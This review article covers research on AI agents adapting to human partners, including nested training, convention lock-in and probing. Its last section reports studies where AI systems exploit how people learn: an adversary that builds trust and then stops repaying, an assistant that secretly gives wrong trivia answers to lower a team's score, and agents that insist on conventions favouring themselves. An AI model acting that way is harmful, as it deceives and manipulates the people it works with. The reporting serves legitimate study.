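The scores are low because the agent and its partner both learned to play with cooks that don't adapt. A level-0 cook never changes its choice of salad, so a level-1 partner learns to wait until that choice is clear. When playing with level-0 cooks, it committed to a salad after them in 85.5% of the episodes in which an ingredient reached the plate. An agent trained on fixed partners tends to wait for the same reason. When two such cooks meet, each may wait for the other, or they may start on different salads and keep switching.

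The level-2 agent trained with partners who wait, so it learned to go first. It committed before its partner in about 80% of episodes, typically by five steps, and when it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's salad 84% of the time. Agents trained on fixed partners went first in 23 to 46% of episodes. Both the waiting and the leading emerged from the training pairings, without explicit programming.

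Going first doesn't require much adaptation, though. Level-0 cooks also go first, and agents trained with them, as the level-1 partners were, succeed with them about 95% of the time. A program that always makes lettuce and onion salad might therefore match NestRL's 82% success rate with the level-1 partners. The language model GPT-6.1 did slightly better than NestRL without any practice. The researchers gave it a text description of the kitchen and a set of high-level actions, and it succeeded in 89% of episodes with the level-1 partners.

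### Partners who can't make every salad

A harder version of the kitchen, with six recipes in three pairs, shows more about what the agent has learned. Each level-1 partner can make only one pair, so an agent that sticks with a salad outside that pair will fail no matter how long it waits for the partner to follow.

In this kitchen, NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28 to 41% for other networks trained on fixed partners and 33% for GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 did improve during a round, from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth. Biswas and colleagues give no nested-training scores for the other networks there, so it isn't clear how much of NestRL's lead comes from its training and how much from its design.

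They attribute the result partly to the agent testing its partner. The agent picks up an ingredient and holds it. If the partner can use it, it fetches a matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps. Otherwise, it fetches one of its own after 29 steps. When the agent's first choice was wrong, it switched in 61% of cases to something the partner could make. It succeeded in 21% of the episodes where it switched and in none where it didn't.

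However, this kind of rescue, where the agent chooses wrongly and then switches successfully, happens in less than 2% of episodes (0.13 × 0.61 × 0.21), as the first choice was already right in 87%. Memory could explain most of those correct first choices. An agent that guesses among three types of partner in the first episode and remembers the answer for the other four would choose correctly in (1/3 + 4)/5 of episodes, which is also 87%. Splitting the first choices by episode would test this explanation.

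### Does nested training rule out private signals?

Biswas and colleagues also prove a theorem. They define a signaling convention as a solution that depends on an arbitrary habit irrelevant to the task, and that is incompatible with every other solution. According to the theorem, no level learns such a convention if three conditions hold:

- The level-0 policies contain no private signals.
- Each later policy earns the highest possible average reward with at least two policies from the level below, and some single policy could be a best response to all of them at once.
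- The lower-level policies stay frozen.

The proof rests on an average. Let Vⱼ(π) be what policy π earns with partner j, and Vⱼ* the most that any policy could earn with that partner. With k partners,

(1/k) · Σ Vⱼ(π) ≤ (1/k) · Σ Vⱼ*

and the two sides are equal only if π is a best response to every partner. The second condition says that equality is possible, so the policy with the highest average must reach it. Such a policy works with partners who use no private signals. A signaling policy works only with its own counterpart, so the learned policy can't be one. The same argument then applies to the next level.

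The second condition is hard to meet. In the lever game, no single policy is a best response both to a partner who always pulls the second lever and to one who always pulls the fourth, because the agent has to guess on the first pull. The condition is easier to meet in the kitchen, where a cook can wait a few steps and still deliver on time. Even there, the researchers' training method values a reward slightly less for each step of delay, so waiting reduces the reward's value, which the theorem doesn't account for.

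In practice, training also only approximates the best policy. Agents with nested training did 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points worse with held-out partners than with their training partners. This drop is far smaller than the 81-point drop for co-trained agents, but it means that agents with nested training still relied somewhat on particular partners.

The definition also covers only signals that work with exactly one counterpart. If all ten level-1 partners picked up the same odd habit from their shared training, an agent could come to depend on that habit without contradicting the theorem, and a person without the habit would still be confused.

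Older results from the card game Hanabi cast doubt on how much protection freezing gives. In Hanabi, players see everybody's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints, and the maximum score is 25 points. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained five levels of agents above a player that acted at random, with each level learning only from the one below. In one version, they trained each level for a day and froze it before starting the next. In the other, they trained all the levels at once. The table gives the average scores of level-5 agents.

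| Training | With the level-4 partner from the same run | With level-4 partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 22.77 | 17.04 |
| All levels at once | 23.47 | 23.16 |

Agents trained one level at a time formed the private habits that freezing is meant to prevent. In about 20% of games with partners from other runs, they played too many wrong cards and lost all their points, compared with 0.4% of games with their own partner. Cui and colleagues explain that each level overfitted to a single unchanging policy, and that the levels above then picked up its quirks. When all the levels trained at once, each agent met many versions of the level below and couldn't rely on the details of any one.

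This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires at least two partners per level and the Hanabi agents had one. But it suggests that variety among the partners protects an agent more than freezing them does. Repeating the kitchen experiment with one, two and ten frozen partners would test this directly.

### Where the held-out partners come from

The held-out partners come from the same training procedure as the training partners, with different random seeds, and they learned from the same three level-0 cooks. The scores therefore show that the agent can work with new partners trained this way, but not that it can work with somebody who insists on a favorite salad, forgets what happened or expects the agent to follow.

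How the researchers chose these partners may also have widened the gap in the results. To keep the training and test groups different, they picked groups whose level-1 members did badly when paired with each other. But two level-1 partners can also fail simply because both wait. An agent trained on fixed partners closely resembles a level-1 partner, so this choice could have lowered its score in particular.

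Results have also changed between versions of the work. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier summary with eight held-out partners, reported 90% for the proposed method, 57.5% for the next best and 0% for LIAM. In the November version, LIAM reaches 50% with fixed partners and 70% with nested training. Differences between networks evidently depend a good deal on the setup.

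The level-1 partners learned their behavior through reinforcement learning, by earning points with three simple programs. None of them is a model fitted to people. The researchers list partners based on human behavior as future work, so for now the evidence about people comes from a user study.

### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 people online. Each played two five-episode rounds with NestRL and two with PACE, in the kitchen where everyone can make every salad. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). On a 7-point scale, people rated NestRL more adaptive (4.42 compared with 2.56) and felt less rushed with it. They also rated it more proactive, but that difference wasn't significant.

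These delivery rates are close to those in simulation, which were 82% for NestRL and 56% for PACE. This suggests that level-1 partners may be able to replace people, at least for predicting overall success in this task.

People may have followed NestRL's lead partly because of how the study prepared them. Everyone first played two practice rounds with rule-based partners, and the instructions said that the AI might prefer different recipes. If the practice partners resembled the level-0 cooks, participants had just had a short version of level-1 training.

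Within a round, deliveries rose from one episode to the next with NestRL and stayed roughly flat with PACE, and the difference in slope was significant (p = 0.008). The researchers interpret this as the agent adapting to the person, but the person could equally be learning to follow an agent that goes first. Replaying the later episodes with the agent's memory cleared would help distinguish between these explanations.

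The study also compared a NestRL agent with nested training to a PACE agent trained on fixed partners, so the two differed in both network and training. In simulation, nested training raised PACE to 83%. A human study comparing PACE with and without nested training would show more clearly what the training contributes.

### Other ways to make partners react

*ConventionPlay* (2026), which is closely related to NestRL's harder kitchen, also trains an agent with adaptive partners, but mixes in fixed ones and limits which conventions the adaptive partners know. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of mixture. Its agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They spend half of their training games with other learning agents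 and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate, while agents trained only with another learner ended up betraying each other. Adding fixed partners can therefore make co-training lead to cooperation, at least in this game, where the players' interests conflict more than two cooks' do.

Other researchers change the set of partners as the agent improves. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training the agent and generating teammates that expose its weaknesses. This doesn't by itself make any one teammate adapt to the agent during a game. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) trains an agent to adjust to its partner, but each partner keeps one pretrained policy for the whole episode.

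An agent also seems to learn more about its partner when it can affect what the partner does. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) gave Overcooked agents partners who worked at different speeds on two jobs. Some agents could choose which job the partner did, and the researchers could read the partner's speeds much more accurately from these agents' memories than from the others'. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) rewarded agents during training for influencing their partners, and reported better team performance in a 30-person study with teams of two people and one agent.

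However, a robot's influence on people can wear off. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that cuts in front of people to make them slow down. This works a few times, and then drivers start speeding up to block the car. The paper's robot estimates how its current actions will change the person's later responses. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, it maintained its influence across more than 25 interactions better than robots that assumed people's responses were fixed.

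The clearest example of training with a hand-written learner comes from drone racing. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a coach that shares the controls with a student and decides how much to help. The simulated student's skill level can rise after a success or a failure, and can fall after a success. In the simulation, beginners gain most from successes, and skilled students learn more from mistakes. The researchers varied the probabilities of these skill changes between training episodes, and rewarded the coach for each rise in skill instead of for fast laps. In a study with 33 people, the coach cut lap times by 27.9%, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. The coach differed from those methods in other ways too, such as reacting to the drone's position, so we can't attribute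 the whole difference to the simulated student.

The student in that simulator follows a few explicit rules, and NestRL's level-1 partners could too. Nested training only requires partners whose settings stay fixed while their behavior responds to the agent. Bounded-memory partners with a range of adaptability values would meet this requirement, as would CHAI partners that keep their records for a whole round. A developer could base such partners on human data and train the level-2 agent in the same way.

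## Why do pairs keep poor conventions, and can an agent lead them to better ones?

In the three-salad kitchen, every salad earned the same reward, so it didn't matter which one the agent led its partner to. Often, though, one convention is better than another, and the pair is already using the worse one. Suppose two people have always pulled the second lever for 1 point a round, and then learn that pulling the fourth lever together would earn 2. If one of them switches first, both earn nothing until the other follows, so each may wait for the other and the pair stays on the second lever. Lock-in means that a pair keeps using a convention although both partners know or could learn a better one.

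### Large groups and pairs

The best-known evidence comes from experimental economics. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a number from 1 to 7. A person's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each person earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. But a person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

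*Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31% of people chose 7 in the first round and 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and the lowest number was 1 in all seven sessions. No one could do better by choosing a higher number alone, because each step up cost that person 10 cents and didn't raise the group's lowest number.

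Pairs did much better. In *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, Devetag and Ortmann note that two people who stayed together for the whole game were able to reach the best outcome. When people changed partners every round, their choices showed little or no trend. Group size matters because one cautious person can spoil the result. If each of the others has a 90% chance of choosing 7, a person in a pair can be 90% confident that their partner will choose it, but a person with 14 others can be only 23% confident that all of them will. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

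That is encouraging for an agent with one human partner, but the experiment was easy for pairs because everybody had the payoff table and could see that 7 was the best number. The people who carried a table with a robot didn't know that one direction was better, and speakers who have settled on a name for a tangram have no payoff table for comparing it with other names.

In a related experiment, groups of nine played a game in which payoffs depended on the median choice instead of the lowest. Crawford reports that every group settled on its first-round median, even though this differed between groups and was usually not the best choice. Early chance events have a similar effect on CHAI agents. An agent trying to establish a good convention therefore has the most influence before the pair has settled on one.

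### What gets a group to move

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, created lock-in deliberately and then tried to end it. They put people into "firms" of four for 30 rounds. Each person chose an effort level of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and earned

200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the firm)

where B is a bonus rate. It was 6 for the first ten rounds. Raising one's effort from 0 to 10 then cost 50 for certain and brought in 60 if all three others did the same. To break even, a person had to think each of the others was about 94% likely to join in. By round 10, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms.

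In most firms, the researchers then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14. At 14, the confidence an employee needs in each colleague falls to about 71%. (The paper gives 76%, which doesn't match its own payoffs.) Of the 38 firms that had been at 0 and got a raise, 15 had all four people at maximum effort by round 20, while 11 were still at 0. Firms without a raise didn't improve, so a pause and a fresh start weren't enough.

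The larger raise worked no better than the smaller ones. All four people reached maximum effort in 7 of the 24 stuck firms raised to 14, compared with 8 of the 14 firms raised to 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper infer that the raise worked mainly as a signal to increase effort together. Most people already knew that high effort would be better for everyone, but lacked a reason to expect the others to try it now.

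After the signal, a firm's success seemed to depend on how many people made a large move at once, although this relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. More cautious colleagues often followed these early movers within a few rounds. It probably helped that everybody could see all four effort levels, since firms in a companion study recovered much less often when people saw only the lowest one. An agent that tries to lead should make its attempt easy to see, because a partner who notices only that the round failed can't follow the agent's lead.

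Better conventions also tended to last. Ten firms had their bonus rate cut from 14 back to 6 for the last ten rounds. Their average effort fell sharply but stayed above its original level, and two of them stayed at the maximum throughout. An agent may therefore need to push only briefly, because the new convention is then protected in the same way the old one was.

One finding directly relevant to simulators concerns the length of the history. When the raise came after 20 bad rounds instead of 10, people responded just as strongly at first, but the early movers gave up sooner if others didn't follow, and the overall effect was slightly weaker. People's behavior thus fell between that of a bounded-memory partner, for whom the extra ten rounds would make no difference, and that of a fictitious-play partner, who would need about twice as many misses to switch. This is only a hint, since these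 were groups of four with a public signal, and 20 rounds is still a short history.

Brandts and Cooper also fitted several standard learning models, including experience-weighted attraction and a version with forward-looking players, and none reproduced the strong response to a raise. Real people who ignored the raise at first often increased their effort a few rounds later, once they saw others doing so, whereas simulated people kept their effort low and dragged the firm back down. An agent trained with such models would underestimate how worthwhile it is to lead real people.

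### Labels that outlast their purpose

Lock-in also occurs in language, where it does less harm. In a 1996 study by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, people played a card-sorting game and took turns describing the pictures. When the cards included several shoes, "shoe" wasn't enough, so pairs settled on something more specific, such as "pennyloafer". Later the other shoes were removed, so "shoe" would have been enough. *Common Ground*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, presents this as a test of whether speakers choose the simplest expression that works or keep the one they have been using together.

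Loy (2021) notes in *Speakers Align With Their Partner's Overspecification During Interaction* that speakers often kept using "pennyloafer" with the same partner but tended to go back to "shoe" with a new one. The longer label seems to have been specific to the pair, because the common habit of giving more detail than a listener needs would have continued with the new partner.

The penalty for a mismatch, which keeps the lever players on a poor convention, doesn't explain very well why speakers keep saying "pennyloafer". A listener who knows that word would almost certainly understand "shoe", so a speaker could switch alone with little risk. Perhaps speakers expect a new word to make the listener wonder whether they mean a new object. Or they may have no reason to look for a shorter word when the current one works. In the second case, an agent could improve the convention just by saying "shoe"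 once.

### Comply or insist?

With the levers, an agent that changes alone does lose reward, and whether the change is worthwhile depends on how readily the partner adapts and how many rounds are left. Suppose T rounds remain. The current convention gives a reward of 1 per round, the better one gives 2, and a mismatch gives 0. An agent that keeps to the current convention earns T in total.

An agent that insists on the better convention always misses in the first round, because the partner hasn't yet seen a reason to change. After each miss, the partner switches with probability a, the adaptability. The chance that the partner still hasn't switched by round t is (1 − a)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding these chances over all T rounds gives the expected number of misses, (1 − (1 − a)ᵀ)/a. The agent earns 2 in every other round, so its expected total is

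2 · [ T − (1 − (1 − a)ᵀ)/a ]

| | T = 5 | T = 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Insist, a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insist, a = 0.05 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 160.2 |
| Insist, a = 0.25 | 3.9 | 32.0 | 192.0 |
| Insist, a = 0.5 | 6.1 | 36.0 | 196.0 |

With 20 rounds left, insisting is better if a is above about 0.08. The threshold is about 0.36 with 5 rounds left and less than 0.02 with 100. So in a long collaboration, even a very stubborn partner is worth persuading, provided they will eventually switch.

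A stationary simulator sets adaptability, a, to 0, so an agent trained with one always learns to comply. If the agent then played with people whose adaptability was 0.25, it would miss 12 of the 32 points it could have scored in a 20-round game.

The agent usually doesn't know a in advance, which makes a third strategy, probing, useful. A probing agent departs from a partner's current convention to find out whether they can follow another. Suppose half of all partners have a = 0.25 and the other half never switch. Over 20 rounds, always complying earns 20 and always insisting earns 16 on average. An agent that tries the better convention for up to five rounds, and goes back if the partner hasn't followed, earns about 22, assuming that a partner who hasn't switched by then stays with the old convention. Trying for four or six rounds is almost as good.

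### Finding the conventions in a task

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin designed *ConventionPlay* to produce agents that probe. Their method first needs a list of the conventions that a task allows, and it gets one from cross-play scores, which measure how well separately trained policies do when paired with each other. The researchers train many policies by self-play from different random starting points, pair each with every other, and record the average return. For four policies in the lever example, the scores might look like this:

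| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and B have identical rows, so they follow the same convention, and C and D follow another. Real scores are noisier, and the paper tries two ways of sorting them. Spectral clustering groups policies whose rows are similar. Matrix factorization looks for a set of memberships Z and convention values W that reproduce the whole table:

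score of i with j ≈ Σ Zᵢₛ · Wₛ · Zⱼₛ

The subscript s indexes the conventions, Zᵢₛ is how strongly policy i belongs to convention s, and Wₛ is the reward from that convention. In the example, the values are 2 and 1.

Both methods need the number of conventions as an input, and in the main experiments the researchers supplied it from their knowledge of the task. The factorization also assumes that any two policies with the same convention can work together. This assumption fails if the convention is a division of labor and nothing in the task shows who should take which role. For example, if the convention is that one cook chops and the other delivers, two cooks who both chop would score poorly together even though each is following the convention.

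Sorting the policies by convention helps even without probing. Self-play produces some conventions far more often than others, so an agent trained on the raw population rarely practices with the rare ones. In one test, four conventions gave the same reward but allowed 1, 1, 2 and 6 actions, and most policies settled on the one that allowed 6. When the researchers gave each convention equal weight in training, the agent's return with an even mix of partners rose by up to 40%. The even mix is an assumption, though, and people probably favor some conventions heavily, not necessarily the ones that self-play produces most often.

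### Partners who can follow only some conventions

The next step is to train adaptive partners with limited abilities. Each gets a random set of at least two, but not all, of the conventions and learns to work with policies that follow any convention in its set. Its weights are then frozen. The final agent trains with a mix of these partners and the original policies, which each follow one convention.

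Probing is worthwhile because each partner can follow some conventions but not others. The agent has to discover which ones its partner knows and then choose the best of those. It wouldn't need to probe if every partner had a single fixed convention, which it could just follow, or if every partner could follow any convention, since it could then start with the best one and wait for the partner to follow. The paper compares the agent to a chef who joins a kitchen where most of the cooks can chop and sauté, but only some can use a specialized tool.

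The researchers tested the agent in three tasks. In the first, two players each choose one of eight actions in each of 20 trials and score if they match. In the second, they meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they build an object together using one of five sequences of tools. The test partners included fixed partners, newly trained limited partners, and hand-coded partners that adapt. In the matching game, for example, a hand-coded partner repeats its default action until it sees the agent choose another action it knows, then copies that action for the rest of the game.

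The table shows the results when every convention had a different value. The maximum score in the task is 100, but many partners can't reach it with anyone. The best score among the other methods is in parentheses.

| Task | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-coded adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 (37.4) | 52.6 (48.1) | 17.2 (15.9) |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 (56.5) | 66.1 (53.7) | 36.6 (27.9) |
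| Task-Relay | 44.7 (44.3) | 53.7 (14.5) | 58.6 (24.8) |

(These are the scores with spectral clustering, which did better than matrix factorization in most of these tests.)

The researchers summarize the results for conventions that differ in value as gains of 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and losses of 0 to 5% with fixed ones. The agent beat the best alternative by only a few points in the matching game but scored more than twice as much in Task-Relay. Part of the Task-Relay advantage comes from the agent going first, which ends the kind of deadlock the cooks had in the NestRL experiments, whether or not the agent picks a better convention.

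### What probing costs

Probing for a better convention wastes steps when the partner can't change. The researchers paired each agent with a partner fixed on the least valuable convention in the matching game, where an agent has the most reason to probe. *ConventionPlay* agents probed for 3 to 6 steps, a noticeable share of the 20 trials, before adopting the partner's convention, compared with 1 to 3 steps for most of the other methods.

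The loss can exceed 5%. In a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions were better than others, the agent scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best alternative scored 81.3. The size of the loss also depends on the measure. In the matching game with fully different values, the agent got 86% of what each fixed partner could have achieved, while one of the older methods got 95%. Raw scores probably obscure this gap because the agent spends longest probing partners with low-value conventions, who contribute little to the average.

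Another test varied how long partners could adapt. Each partner could change its convention for a set number of steps, after which it always repeated its last action. If partners stopped adapting almost immediately, the agent did slightly worse than the leading alternatives, but its advantage grew the longer they kept adapting. So the method outperforms those alternatives only if enough partners can still adapt when the agent meets them.

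All the partners in these tests were simulated, and they refuse conventions for different reasons than people do. A hand-coded partner that knows a convention copies it as soon as the agent shows it, so one refusal is nearly conclusive evidence that it doesn't know the convention. A bounded-memory partner may refuse several times before switching, as many people in Brandts and Cooper's firms did. An agent trained with partners that copy immediately might try each alternative once or twice and give up on a person who needed a few more rounds. Adding partners with low but positive adaptability to training would be a simple way to address this.

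### When the person prefers the old way

In *ConventionPlay*'s tasks, both players receive the same reward, so a convention with a higher reward is by definition better for both. But people can have reasons for a convention that the task's score leaves out. A cook may keep the knives on the left because of an injured shoulder, and a couple may like their long name for something because of how they came up with it. The paper notes that personal context and earlier interactions shape the conventions people settle on, but its agent cannot represent the value such conventions have for them.

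In the lever calculation, even a small preference for the familiar convention can reverse the answer. Suppose that convention is worth an extra b to the person in every round, on top of the 1 point it scores. Keeping it for 20 rounds is then worth 20(1 + b) to the person. Insisting with a = 0.25 yields about 32, so the person would be better off if the agent had complied whenever b is above 0.6. The agent's score would still rise from 20 to 32, because its reward doesn't include the person's loss.

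Adaptability doesn't reveal this loss either, because someone who gives way reluctantly looks the same as someone who welcomes the suggestion. People in the table-carrying and bottle experiments did trust a robot less if it always insisted. Refusals are also ambiguous, because a person may be unable to follow, may not have noticed the attempt, or may not want to change. More probing can help if the person hasn't noticed, but it only annoys someone who doesn't want to change.

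If the agent can talk, it can describe the alternative and ask whether the person wants to switch, which is less wasteful than several failed rounds and lets the person give a reason. If it can't, a developer could limit the number of probes and have the agent treat a return to the old convention as a refusal, so that it doesn't try again every session. Training for this would require simulated partners who can follow the better convention but prefer the old one, and a reward that takes their preference into account. *ConventionPlay* doesn't include such partners, because its partners vary only in what they are able to do.

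## How can each side exploit the way the other learns?

One side exploits the other's learning when it acts now to change what the other learns, for its own later benefit. An agent that leads its partner to a better convention is influencing what the partner learns, and it could use the same influence to get a convention that suits only itself. People can do this to agents too.

### Two players who prefer different levers

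Suppose the second lever now pays the person 2 and the agent 1, while the fourth pays the agent 2 and the person 1. A mismatch still pays nothing. The pair has been pulling the second lever, and 20 rounds remain.

| | Agent's total | Person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 20 | 40 |
| Agent insists, and the person's adaptability is 0.5 | 36 | 18 |
| Agent insists, but gives up after 5 misses because the person holds out | 15 | 30 |
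| Neither ever gives way | 0 | 0 |
| They alternate between the levers | 30 | 30 |

If the agent insists, the pair misses about twice before the person switches. Their combined total falls from 60 to 54, but the agent's own total rises by 16. An agent trained on its own reward will therefore learn to insist with partners who give in.

The person can do the same. If the agent always gives up after n misses, a person who knows this earns 2(20 − n) by holding out, compared with 19 by switching after the first miss, so holding out is better for any n up to 10. Economists call this strategic teaching, because the player accepts losses now to teach the other side what to expect. In the hallway experiment, some people refused to move because the robot had given way to them earlier. This shows that they had learned how the robot behaved, but not that they had insisted earlier in order to teach it.

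### A shared score that leaves out a cost

A robot and a person who share the same reward still have a conflict if that reward leaves out something that matters to the person. Suppose they make soup together, and each round one of them has to fetch the onions or there is no soup. Each soup adds 1 to the team's score, and each trip by the robot subtracts 0.1 for battery use. A trip by the person takes effort that is as bad for them as losing 0.4 points, but the score omits it.

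A robot that always fetches the onions earns the team 90 points in 100 rounds. If the robot instead waits for a person with an adaptability of 0.5 to fetch them, the pair loses about two soups before the person takes over all the fetching, and the score rises to 98. The developer sees only the higher score, but the person's benefit, counting effort, falls from 90 to about 59.

### Three experiments with people and adaptive machines

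Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested what happens when a person and a machine have different costs. Each person moved a cursor left or right, which set a number h, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The machine set another number, m, which the person couldn't see. The height of the bar depended on the person's cost,

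½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

while the machine's algorithm tried to reduce a different cost,

½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when both are 0. The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different learning rule for the machine and a new group of 20 people.

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m during the trial by gradient descent, which means taking repeated steps that reduce its cost:

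m ← m − α(m − h)

At α = 0, the machine kept m at −0.2, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone. At α = 1, the machine immediately copied h, so people effectively controlled both numbers. They settled near the best outcome for themselves given that the machine would copy them. The machine's fast adaptation made the person the leader in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one side leads and the other follows with its best response.

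In the second experiment, the machine set its action m to a multiple of the person's action h, plus a constant. It changed the constant slightly between two trials to measure how h responded. It then chose the multiple that would be best if the person kept responding that way, and repeated the process ten times. Play moved toward a point where each side correctly predicts how the other responds, which favored the person at the machine's expense. The change in how the two sides responded to each other was statistically significant, but the change in their actions was not.

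In the third experiment, the machine varied the multiple itself and kept moving it in whichever direction reduced the machine's cost. Both numbers ended up near 0, the machine's optimum, and the machine didn't need to know or estimate the person's cost to steer the person there. This can happen because, when m = (5/11)h, the terms (2/15)h and −(22/75)m in the person's cost cancel out, and the person does best at h = 0.

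| Machine's behavior | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapts (experiment 1, α = 0) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person (experiment 1, α = 1) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Predicts the person's responses (experiment 2) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its own responses to cut its cost (experiment 3) | 0.096 | 0 |

(These are the costs at the outcomes that game theory predicts, calculated from the formulas above. They aren't averages from the experiments.)

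The machines in the second and third experiments started by copying the person, so the second row is the starting point for both. The machine in the third experiment left people worse off than at the start, but still better off than with a machine that never adapted. A developer who compared it only with the non-adaptive machine would conclude it helped people.

People in the third experiment responded sensibly to what the bar showed them. But they couldn't see m, each trial lasted 20 seconds, and their payment was fixed at $2, so they had little opportunity or reason to work out how the machine was learning. Chasnov and colleagues point out that people who worked this out could reduce the machine's advantage. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well people can teach a machine strategically.

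### Adversaries trained on models of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used simulated people to train programs that manipulate real ones. They trained a neural network on recorded games to predict people's choices, froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. They then tested the adversary on new people. Carroll and colleagues trained their cooperative agent in much the same way.

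In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary tried to make them prefer one of them. Before each choice, it decided which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time. The adversary tended to assign rewards to the target when people were likely to choose it, and to the other square when people were unlikely to choose that one, so those rewards went unnoticed.

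In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and refrain from pressing it when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials by reordering the symbols.

The third task is closest to a partnership. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. When the researchers trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to build trust, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than when repayments were random. When they trained it to equalize the players' earnings, it narrowed the gap, so the same method could help or harm people depending on the objective.

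Adversaries can also exploit how a team learns whom to trust. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, had 25 teams of three students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, team members divided points among one another and the assistant according to how much they trusted each answer. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds and then secretly tried to lower the team's score. It chose when to give wrong answers using a model of how the team's trust would change.

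When the attack used a machine-learning model fitted to data from such teams, it significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams (p < 0.01). When it used a simpler cognitive model, the average score of the other 12 teams also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05), but they also differed in how they planned ahead and in their objectives, so the accuracy of the trust model may not explain all of it. The machine-learning model did predict more accurately how people assigned points, which suggests that more accurate simulations of people can make manipulation more effective.

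### Training an agent to influence another learner

Researchers call methods that deliberately influence another agent's learning "opponent shaping", even when the other agent is a teammate. An ordinary learner improves its policy against the other side's current policy. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which instead maximizes

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

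Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' network weights, V₁ is the first agent's expected reward, and Δθ₂ is the second agent's expected next learning step. The first agent can influence that step by changing its own behavior.

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), ordinary learners kept betraying each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but LOLA agents surprised the researchers by rediscovering tit-for-tat. In tit-for-tat, an agent starts by cooperating and betrays the other only in response to a betrayal.

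*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two important limitations of LOLA. LOLA has to know the other player's learning rule, and it considers only the effect on the next learning step. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, avoids both by treating a series of games as one long game. Between games, the other player learns, and an outer agent trained to maximize the total reward over the series chooses the policy for the next game.

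A later method, Advantage Alignment, uses a simpler calculation. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the player would normally expect. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the full formula, which for two players amounts to replacing the agent's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + β · G · A₂

where G is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, A₂ is the other player's advantage, and β is a weight. If the game has gone well for the agent, G is positive, and training favors actions that also help the other player. If it has gone badly, training favors actions that hurt the other player.

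Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models, training one small model as a shaper and another as an ordinary learner. The learner updated its weights after each 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its actions affected the learner's updates. One of their games was Chicken, in which each of two drivers does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. Like the lever game above, Chicken has two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one.

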